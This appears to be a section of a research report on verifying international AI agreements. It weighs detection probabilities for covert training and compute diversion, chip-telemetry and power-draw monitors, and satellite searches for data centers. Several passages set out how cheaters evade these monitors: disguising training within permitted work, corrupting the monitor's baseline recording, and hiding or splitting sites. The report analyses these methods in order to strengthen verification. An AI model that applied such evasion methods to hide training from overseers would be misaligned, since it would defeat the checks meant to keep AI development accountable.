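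Extra sampling doesn't help against forgery. The formula treats each check as a separate chance to catch the cheater, but a forgery method that works on one chip will probably work on all of them. If there is a 20% chance that the cheater has such a method, a sample designed for 90% detection has only a 72% chance of catching them. Checking every chip would raise that to only 80%.

The probability of detecting a forgery also depends on the false alarm rate that inspectors accept. Hardware noise makes two runs of identical training code produce slightly different results, so inspectors must accept a re-run that is close enough. With a stricter tolerance, they catch more forgeries but also reject more honest owners' transcripts. Shavit requires that the test accept a genuine transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, "for some small" δ₁, but never gives δ₁ a value. With 232,000 checks a year,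 an error rate of one in a thousand per check would lead to 232 false accusations a year, while a rate of one in a million would lead to about one every four years.

Shavit therefore gives every part of a complete target except a false alarm rate. Shavit chose the 90% detection probability and calculated how many inspections would achieve it. Doubling the number of inspections would raise it to 99%.

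### How much a covert project could obtain

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation for governments. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way), and the world delays it until 2040. A hidden project could ruin such a deal, so the AI Futures Project also modelled how much compute China might divert.

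The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins an equally competent diversion effort a year before the deal. The forecasters are 80% confident that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

The reasoning behind such low percentages starts with the chip industry. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* explains that the companies and factories that make AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries under their strong influence, and that the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers. Most existing chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records could lead investigators to the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this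 way. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that owners could declare.

The 1.5% of chips that investigators would not find differs from the share China could divert, because some of the missing chips would belong to people unconnected to a covert project. The company Timewell points out in its guide to the plan that the scenario's changelog lists updates into September 2026, so readers who compare the figures should also check the version.

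In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is 1.5 million. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

This is almost a detection probability turned inside out. Shavit fixed the size of the violation and calculated how much inspection would expose it. The AI Futures Project fixed the outcome, a diversion without unambiguous evidence, and estimated the size. If the interval describes the most that China could divert unexposed, and leaves 10% on either side, it is possible to turn it back:

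| Amount China tries to divert | Chance of unambiguous evidence |
|---|---|
| 200,000 H100-equivalents (0.1%) | 10% |
| 1.5 million (0.75%) | 50% |
| 2.8 million (1.4%) | 90% |

These percentages depend on the forecasters' judgement, since nobody can repeat the diversion many times and count how often it is detected. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) writes that many of the forecasting team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. The interval also has no false alarm rate. Governments often have to act on ambiguous evidence, and a table using that weaker standard of proof would show more detections and more false alarms.

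After diverting the chips, a covert project also has to run them for years without anyone noticing. In the scenario, better technology such as reliable lie detectors makes governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Members of the AI Futures Project think a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered even without such technology, though they are less sure of that.

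The plan can work with vague odds of detection because it relies more on keeping covert projects slow. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so open projects have roughly 200 times as much research compute as a covert project with 500,000. The plan expands compute and holds back improvements in algorithms because a covert project can get leaked ideas more easily than chips. Scher and Thiergart aim to make a banned run take 100 times longer for a similar reason.

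An agreement built around a compute threshold could not allow this much hidden compute. Running at 40% of peak, 200,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours and 10^27 in about five months. Even the low end of the interval is enough to break every training ban in the four draft agreements. Whether hiding 0.1% of the world's compute is tolerable therefore depends on what the agreement is trying to prevent.

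Shavit's scheme would also need more inspectors as compute grows. With 200 million H100-equivalents on the list, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.5 million checks a year and 1,500 inspectors. The inspectors still wouldn't find any chips that China had kept off the list.

### An error in a measured share

Dean and Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2040*, published their proposal in November 2026. They want to slow AI down by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share is 66% without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

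Each company would log everything its chips do, along with who ran it and for how long. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the work into categories. One category, capabilities work, includes training better models, producing data for them and running experiments to improve algorithms. The company would publish each category's share of the compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

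Dean and Larsen think this basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure.

The 6% is a measurement error, not the probability of missing a violation. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%, almost a third more. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 21%.

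On that first reading, a regulator can use an error bound to work out which violations are certain to be detected. If the legal limit is 20% and the audit is never off by more than six percentage points, raising an alarm at any measurement above 20% will catch every company whose true share exceeds 26%, but it may also accuse honest companies between 14% and 20%. Raising the alarm only above 26% would protect all honest companies, but would be certain to catch only those above 32%. For companies between 20% and 32%, the chance of an alarm would then depend on how often errors of each size occur, which the bound doesn't specify.

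An audit that measures a share of compute with only a small error can also miss a large training run. For a company with a million H100s, 6% of compute is 60,000 chips. At 40% of peak, they would perform about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a two-week reporting period, more than the entire run that Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid. That may be acceptable to Dean and Larsen, who want to slow a company's research as a whole, but a treaty with a training threshold would need an audit with a much smaller error.

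Readers can calculate a detection probability for one part of the proposal, using the same formula as for chip sampling. Each disclosure would describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities work, the chance that the sample includes at least one such project is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If 1% did, the chance is 26%. This assumes that a reader could recognise a mislabelled project from its description, but Dean and Larsen concede that the line between the categories is hard to define and has many edge cases.

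Sampling would again miss anything outside the records. The loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen include compute that a company uses externally and misclassified capabilities work. They also warn of deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

The proposal was written for companies, and would start by adding the disclosures to the safety frameworks that California law already requires. A company faces courts, auditors and employees who might talk, but a government that breaks a treaty can silence some of them. A related proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, recommends moving from domestic to international limits if that proves feasible. The 6% would then need a new justification, because the people trying to fool the auditor might have a state's resources.

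### Four kinds of number

These figures are easy to confuse because all of them are percentages.

- A calculated probability follows mathematically from stated assumptions. Anyone can check the steps, but the result can still be wrong if, for example, some chips are missing from the list.
- An expert estimate expresses what informed people believe after weighing the evidence. It can cover things that nobody can calculate, such as how well a government would hide a diversion, and its quality depends on their judgement.
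- An error bound limits how far a measurement can be from the truth. It becomes a detection probability only once someone decides which measurements will raise an alarm and learns how the errors vary.
- A binding target is a level of performance that somebody has a duty to achieve. If a treaty required a 90% chance of catching a run of a given size, inspectors who made only half the necessary checks would have a 68% chance and would be failing in their duty.

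| Proposal | Figure | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 232,000 checks a year for 90% detection of a run of about 10^25 FLOP | Calculated probability |
| AI Futures Project | 0.1% to 1.4% of world AI compute diverted without unambiguous evidence | Expert estimate |
| Dean and Larsen | Error of about 6% in an audit of compute use | Error bound |

None of the three numbers is a binding target. Shavit used 90% to illustrate a formula, and the AI Futures Project estimated what its plan would achieve without setting a required level. Dean and Larsen come closest, because they would require every disclosure to include an estimate of its own error rate, but that requirement wouldn't limit how large the error could be.

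Shavit's figure would be the easiest of the three to write into a treaty because it already includes a size, a deadline and a probability. Inspectors could easily show that they had made the required number of checks, but they couldn't show that those checks gave them a 90% chance of detection without also knowing how many chips were missing from the list and how often a forged transcript would pass.

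## First explanation: the measurements are immature

A proposal can't give the probability that a monitor catches hidden training if nobody has tried to hide training from that monitor. Until 2026, researchers could tell AI training apart from other work when the operator cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested operators who disguise it. Researchers published several such tests between June and November 2026, so it is now possible to check how much a lack of measurements explains why proposals seldom state detection probabilities.

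### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point readiness scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has at least a working prototype, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only an idea. The table gives seven of the ratings.

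| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring |
| Software that classifies what chips are doing | Currently deployable with cooperative operators | No systematic tests against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | No published false alarm rate for detecting training |
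| Checks of chip location | Near-term | Possible spoofing on a large scale |
| Operation counters built into chips | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D | No provably secure and efficient protocol |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. A tamper-resistant counter that records every operation on a chip would settle many disputes about compute, but chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years to spread to enough chips. Nobody can measure the detection probability of hardware that might not be in wide use until the 2030s.

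Even a fairly detailed design can be far from being tested. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway for every cable between a data center and the outside world. The gateway would record a fingerprint of all the data passing through. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure cluster check it against the work the operator declared. The design is meant for sites with 100,000 chips or more. Cankaya and colleagues have not built a demonstration device, which they think would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

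A verification method can be ready to use before anyone has measured how often it detects violations. Inspectors could start visiting data centers tomorrow, but nobody would know how often a visit would uncover hidden training. To find out, someone would have to hide some training and send in inspectors who didn't know where it was.

### Three experiments on individual chips

AI chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings, and collecting these doesn't slow the chips down. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings to build a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort activity into categories. Their examples covered ordinary training, disguised training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work such as cryptocurrency mining.

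An operator who controls a chip's software could fake those readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip, where the operator's software can't reach it. They also built a classifier from recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

Kimpson used a similar probe on an H200, but that monitor checks only for departures from permitted work, so it needs no examples of training. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, inside permitted inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

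| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Sample | 1,404 runs, 117 chip-hours | 1,610 recordings of five seconds | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| Main result | 98.9% of training detected | 97% of undisguised recordings classified correctly | At least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training flagged |
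| Detection under the hardest disguise | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | Did not test the hardest disguise from the other two studies |
| False alarms | 3.06% | None from the added rule on the recordings used to tune it | One in 8.35 hours of idling, none in 0.475 hours of inference |

The main results are impressive and weaken the claim that nobody has measured anything, but they don't mean quite what a treaty negotiator might hope.

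### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. Their first classifier, built only from examples of undisguised work, caught between 6% and 96% of the training in the first round, depending on the disguise. Retraining eliminated these misses for disguises included in the examples. For a disguise left out of the examples, detection in the first round still ranged from 59% to 100%. In the last round, the evader could study the inner workings of the previous classifier, which produced the 43–87% detection rates in the table.

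The classifier was right 92.2% of the time, averaged over all 20 families of disguise, when it had no examples of the disguise being tested. That average would be the detection probability only if cheaters picked their disguises at random. A cheater who had run the same experiments would choose the disguise the classifier detected least often, and would have better than even odds of escaping a single check.

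The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect mixes small amounts of training with a lot of permitted work. They raised detection from 48–88% to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for a brief dip in the current. But they designed the rule after seeing the disguise, so the higher figure measures how well a verifier can respond to a known trick. The rule also added some false alarms when they tuned it on some recordings and tested it on others. For the four models with published figures, the disguises slowed the cheater's training by between 28% and 69%.

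Kimpson's 99.9% comes from an easier test. The five disguises did not adapt to the monitor and did not include the one that had worked best in the two earlier studies.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training spread over several chips, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This kind of training is harder to hide because the chips have to exchange data, which leaves more evidence. However, their largest test used eight chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

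All of Rahman and Tajdari's rates also assume that the chip's readings are genuine. To stop an operator who owns the hardware from falsifying the readings, chipmakers would have to protect them inside the chip, sign them on their way to the verifier, and prevent changes to the monitoring software. A treaty could not rely on the existing classifier until such hardware was available.

### Rates that do not carry over

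Kimpson also checked whether a classifier built in one laboratory works on recordings from another, by rebuilding two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data and applying them to the new recordings. Both laboratories used the same chip model and the same kind of probe.

The first version, which Gargiulo and Kulp had strengthened with examples of disguised training, caught all three hidden runs in Kimpson's tests. It also flagged every recording of prefill, in which a language model processes a prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill is a constant part of every company's work in serving a language model. The second version, without those examples, flagged only 2.4% of the prefill recordings but missed one of the hidden runs entirely. A verifier could not have predicted either result from the published accuracy of 97%.

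Some of the difference may come from the equipment, since the two set-ups sampled and filtered the current differently. Kimpson's rebuilt version also reached only 91% accuracy on the original data. But a real data center would have many kinds of chip and hundreds of models, so inspectors there would face larger differences than these.

Kimpson's own monitor has a related weakness because it depends on a recording of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chips. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recording. The monitor was then in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which made it useless, but the fault was easy to notice. In another test, idle time was missing from the part of the recording that defines normal work but present in the part that sets the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden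 episodes, and it raised no alarms on permitted work either. A dishonest operator could suppress alarms in the same way by running some training while the verifier makes the recording.

A monitor may therefore raise no alarm because the site is honest or because the monitor is broken. Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with training runs that the verifier knows about and that are about as hard to detect as a cheater's would be. A detection probability measured once, before installation, would not be enough.

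### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power supply is attractive because the operator can't falsify its readings with software. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use reveals training, because training takes about three times as many operations as inference to process the same amount of text. But to use this, a verifier has to know how much energy the declared work should have taken.

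Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation varies on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. It varied 25-fold, mostly with the number format used in the calculation. Even when the verifier knows the format, it varies about twofold with the data. An operator could do the declared work with little energy, let the verifier assume it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

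Suppose the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity. In the worst case, the hidden work can be as large as the smaller of these two amounts, both as shares of capacity:

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

2 × (1 − h)

The first amount is the energy limit. Declared operations use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, a hidden operation uses at least 0.51, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second amount is the time limit. Hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, but it can run twice as fast in a simpler number format. The two limits meet when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. At that point, the meter can't rule out hidden operations numbering 1.16 times what the chip could perform in the declared format if it did nothing else.

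That worst case may be impossible to reach in practice. In a trial, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 41% of the chip's capacity while drawing the same total energy as an honest run. An alarm based on total energy would go off equally often for the cheat and the honest operator, so its detection probability would equal its false alarm rate.

What else the verifier knows makes an enormous difference:

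| What the verifier can also do or assume | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|
| Confirm the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Re-run the declared work under known conditions | 34% |
| Assume that hidden work costs as much energy as a real language model | 7.1% |
| Exclude idle states that a busy chip could not be in | 5.9% |

Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, but no method for observing clock speed is ready for use. Without that information, re-running the work hardly helps, and the limit stays near 100%. Even a 5.9% limit allows a lot of hidden computation under a strict treaty. If that limit held for a site with 10,000 A100s, the hidden share could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two months. Kimpson and colleagues do not give a limit for a whole site, where the operator could also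 choose how to spread the work across the chips.

These results help explain why authors who recommend power monitoring give no detection probability for it. The probability depends on what else the verifier can check, and could be close to the false alarm rate or quite high.

### A whole site in simulation

A meter can also record how power changes from moment to moment. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference doesn't produce this rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times.

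Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that looks for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole data center and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on simulated recordings because they had none from a real site. With a 1% false alarm rate per five-minute recording, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, which is a modest requirement.

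They then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all. At 43 of these settings, the program still detected the training in at least 95% of the recordings. The strongest disguise, which makes the rhythm very irregular, hid the training in 73% of the five-minute recordings.

The 288 recordings made in a day are not independent chances to catch the cheater, because whether a disguise like that works depends on the run's natural rhythm, which stays the same all day. If they were independent, the disguise would fail within hours, and its chance of escaping detection in all 288 would be practically zero (0.73^288). In fact, the program detected some runs in most recordings and others in only 1–7% of them. Of 200 runs simulated for a full day, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% by the end. Watching longer would not have caught 25 of the rest.

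The disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but it makes each operation contribute less to training. In an experiment with a very small language model, Kimpson and colleagues needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after they had tuned the training to suit the disguise. At the higher figure, a cheater who could otherwise complete a forbidden run in three days would need nearly six. That delay is significant, but a determined government could accept it, and it is far short of the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart aim for.

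Both the training and the honest work are simulated, which is the biggest reservation about the result. The training model uses published measurements of data centers, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Some legitimate work, such as running a large batch of prompts through a model overnight, is also rhythmic and could set off the alarm. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw could weaken the signal, and data centers may install it for ordinary reasons. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test with many real chips but do not yet have the hardware.

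### The problem of repeated looks

The 87% comes with a false alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole period of observation, however long that lasts. Ordinary tests can't limit false alarms in this way. If each five-minute recording has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest site has a 94% chance of at least one false alarm each day. The verifier could use a stricter threshold and decide in advance to watch for exactly one day. But if the verifier keeps testing until a result looks suspicious, even an honest site will eventually produce one.

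An anytime-valid test solves this by keeping a running total of the evidence. Kimpson and colleagues compare each recording's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated recordings of honest work, and calculate

p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high) / 5,001

They turn p into a multiplier, 1 / (2√p). An unremarkable score, with p = 0.5, gives a multiplier of 0.71. A score in the top 1% gives at least 5, and one higher than all 5,000 honest scores gives 35. The total starts at 1 and is multiplied by each new recording's multiplier, and the alarm goes off when it passes 1,000. Two of the highest possible scores in a row are enough, because 35 × 35 is more than 1,000.

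For an honest site, the multipliers average 1, so the verifier is like a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair casino and bets everything on each round. The gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000 dollars, no matter how long the game goes on. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, the test raised three false alarms (0.15%), which is consistent with that limit.

With this guarantee, detection is slower if the operator behaves honestly at first. The multipliers of an honest site average 1 only because a few large ones balance many small ones, so the total usually shrinks. After one honest day it would typically be about 10^-24, and raising the alarm would then take 18 of the highest possible scores, or an hour and a half of blatant training. After an honest year, it would take about 20 days of blatant training. Kimpson and colleagues tested only runs that were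 already under way when the monitoring began.

A verifier could avoid this by restarting the test every day, but each restart brings a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 honest sites, that is about one false alarm a day. Governments using an anytime-valid test therefore still have to choose between quick detection and few false alarms, but they can state the false alarm rate for a whole period of monitoring, which is the form an agreement would need.

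### From one chip to 100,000

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. For a single chip, that sounds tolerable. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would have

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000

false alarms an hour, about three every second.

The true figure could be far from 11,000 because it rests on a single event. If false alarms occur at random at a constant rate, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with a site-wide rate of about 600 to 54,000 an hour (a 90% confidence interval). The chip was also idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours. It spent less than half an hour on permitted inference, and although the monitor raised no alarm in that time, the test was too short to exclude a rate of 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across the site. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% rate has a similar problem, since it would produce about 370,000 false alarms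 an hour across 100,000 chips if it applies to each 30-second stretch.

Measuring the false-alarm rate properly would be easy, since it only requires watching chips do honest work. To show with 95% confidence that a chip has less than one false alarm a year, a verifier needs about three chip-years with no alarms. About a thousand chips could supply that in just over a day. Even then, a site with 100,000 chips might have as many as 11 false alarms an hour. To show that the whole site has fewer than one a day, all 100,000 chips would have to run for three days with no alarms.

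Pooling the signals would work far better. If each honest chip is in alarm 0.1% of the time, the top of Kimpson's estimate for idle chips, then about 100 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, give or take 10. If the verifier responded only when more than 200 chips were in alarm at once, false alarms would practically disappear, and a training run on 1,000 chips would still stand out. The verifier would probably miss a run on fewer than 100 chips, but 100 H100s running at 40% of peak would need more than nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

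Pooling alarms across chips only works if the chips raise false alarms independently, and in a data center they often would not. When a company installs new software or starts serving a new model, thousands of chips change their behavior at the same time. Kimpson's monitor flagged 100% of one kind of permitted work when the recording did not include it. If something like that happened across a site, all the chips would raise alarms at once, and counting them would not help. The false alarm rate of a pooled system depends mostly on how often such events occur, which no experiment on one chip can measure.

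A single meter for the whole site pools the signals automatically, and the simulated test needs only one alarm threshold per site. Tests on real hardware have so far covered at most eight chips at a time, and the whole-site test was a simulation. None of the studies tested a complete monitoring system on a working data center.

### How much immaturity can explain

All eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare date from 2024 or 2025, before any of these experiments. When Wasil and colleagues asked for detection that was "very likely", or Baker and colleagues described the strengths of their methods in words, they had no measured rates for disguised training to quote. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power draw, but by November several did. Immaturity is therefore a good explanation for missing performance figures.

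This explanation works less well for figures that need no experiment. In 2023, Shavit calculated a detection probability for chips that could not yet store the necessary fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues did the same for part of their unbuilt gateway. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records and inspectors check 3,200 at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or 96%, provided they recognise it. Other authors could have published similar figures and stated their assumptions.

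Immaturity is an even weaker explanation for the lack of targets. A government can decide what a monitor must achieve before knowing what it can achieve, and that decision would help engineers. Without a target, each group of experimenters picked its own standard. Kimpson's 5% false-alarm rate applied to five-second stretches, while Kimpson and colleagues allowed 1% per five-minute recording and 0.1% per period of observation. Rahman and Tajdari leave the choice open, and suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to offend its customers. Nobody can rank these monitors by their published results because the rates refer to different things. The measurements are therefore immature partly because there is no target.

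If authors omitted detection probabilities only because nobody had measured them, proposals written from 2027 onwards should begin to include rates for individual instruments at declared sites and list the disguises those rates cover. Rates for complete systems would have to wait for tests on working data centers. These experiments don't help with hidden sites, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can attach a probe to it.

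## Second explanation: there is no agreed threat model

A threat model is a description of who might cheat, what resources they would have, and how hard they would try to conceal it. The probability of detecting a hidden data center depends on all three, so it has no definite value without a threat model.

Suppose a search would find 95% of the sites that careless violators build and 20% of the sites that careful ones build. A government that expects nine in ten violators to be careless would put the detection probability at 87.5%, while one that expects nine in ten to be careful would put it at 27.5%, even though both have the same satellites and analysts. Their estimates might also go out of date quickly, because inspectors would catch the careless violators first and the others would learn from it.

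### Who the proposals expect to cheat

Dean and Larsen, who want to limit how fast companies improve AI, mostly worry about companies that mislead their auditors. Work on international agreements usually assumes a stronger opponent. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want methods that work even against states determined to conceal violations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, assumes that a government colludes with all its domestic companies and has the best hackers in the world.

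A state is harder to catch than a company partly because it can block some search methods. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that satellites need nobody's permission, but aircraft need access to airspace, and monitoring electricity use requires help from utilities. A government looking for an illegal data center on its own territory can use all three methods, but on a rival's territory it may have only satellites. The rival could also generate the data center's electricity itself. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

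Authors also consider very different amounts of hidden compute. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) studies a state that puts 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place on the seabed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers could train a large model across several data centers far apart with little loss of efficiency, so small data centers matter as well.

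| | Who cheats | Where the compute is | How carefully they hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen | A company | In its own records, under the wrong label | Executives may deceive auditors |
| Baker and colleagues | A state | Thousands of chips, in known or hidden sites or scattered | Determined to conceal |
| Harack and colleagues | A state | Large and small data centers | May cite military or intelligence secrecy |
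| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | A state and all its companies | Mainly monitored chips doing forbidden work | Expert, but stops if exposure is too likely |
| Teague and colleagues | A well-resourced state | One site with 100,000 H100-equivalents | Accepts high costs and long delays |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Anyone with enough chips | Sites with 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Both with and without concealment |

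Most of these authors agree that the opponent to plan for is a determined state, but they differ much more on the amount of compute involved. Teague and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would confine even groups of 16 to monitored facilities. Searchers could look for the large site's power supply and construction crews, but those signs would be of little help in finding 16 H100s, which fit in two servers.

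A cheat can also choose the scale by dividing its chips among several sites. If the inspectors' chances of finding each site are independent, ten sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with a 20% chance of discovery, give them an 89% chance of finding at least one. A hundred sites of 1,000 with a 1% chance each give them 63%, and a thousand sites of 100 with a 0.01% chance each give them 10%. Splitting makes discovery less likely only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. Splitting also limits the loss from a discovery, since one site out of a hundred holds only 1% of the chips, although its staff or records might lead inspectors to the others.

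Two technical trends make small sites more important. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. They also expect training methods that need less communication between chips to let developers use smaller, scattered facilities. A detection probability for a 10,000-chip site could therefore become less relevant over the years, even if it remained correct.

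### Looking for cooling towers

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognises data centers in satellite images, provides the main public measurement of how well such a search works. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

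Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this result to the cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings when seen from above.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
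| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | 43% have them |

The largest of these sites would fit on about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd. The smallest would fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre shipping container. The middle case is less clear than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest when they call a chiller plant on a small or medium-sized building unremarkable. By their own figures, the 3% of buildings with central chillers contain 19% of all commercial floor space, so most of that equipment serves big buildings. A better classifier might find some sites of this size.

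How much confidence a perfect score above 10 megawatts justifies depends on the number of sites tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. A classifier with a true miss rate of about 3/n would still find all n sites in a test 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic that applies to Shavit's random checks of chips.

| Sites tested, none missed | True miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
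| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A classifier would have to detect 29 sites without a miss to support a claim of 90% detection with 95% confidence, and 299 to support a claim of 99%. There may be only 335 data centers above 10 megawatts in the world, according to the lower end of the estimate Koopmanschap and Barten use, so testing the 99% claim might require nearly all of them.

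The four misses are even weaker evidence, because a classifier that finds 52% of small sites would miss four in a row about one time in 20. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection threshold could lie anywhere in that range or somewhat above it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that someone who tried harder might find smaller facilities.

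They also do not say how often the classifier mistook ordinary buildings for data centers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 to check, several times the number of large data centers on Earth. Electricity records could shorten the list, but cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw a steady load day and night, as data centers do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

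### Sites that someone has hidden

All of this concerns owners who do nothing to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable in that case. If owners actively conceal their sites, the two cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also warn that researchers have hardly studied concealment and that what is possible is very uncertain.

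Whether such a site would ruin an agreement depends on the threshold above which the agreement bans training. A site at the bottom of that range would need eight years to reach the highest proposed threshold but only three days to reach the lowest. A site at the top would reach the highest in about nine and a half months.

There is no good way to choose how much to lower the classifier's perfect score to account for concealment. The 3/n rule works only if future cases resemble the ones in the test, and a person who hides a data center is trying to change the very features the classifier relies on. If the owner puts the cooling equipment underground or inside a large factory that already has cooling towers, the classifier might do no better than chance. More tests on ordinary data centers would make the estimate for those data centers more precise, but would not show how well the classifier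 detects hidden ones.

The choice of test cases makes the problem worse. Testing a classifier requires a list of known data centers, and sites get onto such lists because they are easy to learn about. *Methodology*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes finding data centers through news reports, satellite images and the organisation's earlier research, then studying them using permits and company disclosures. A covert site would have no press release and probably no accurate permit. Even if a list included a few formerly secret sites, they would only be ones that had failed to stay secret.

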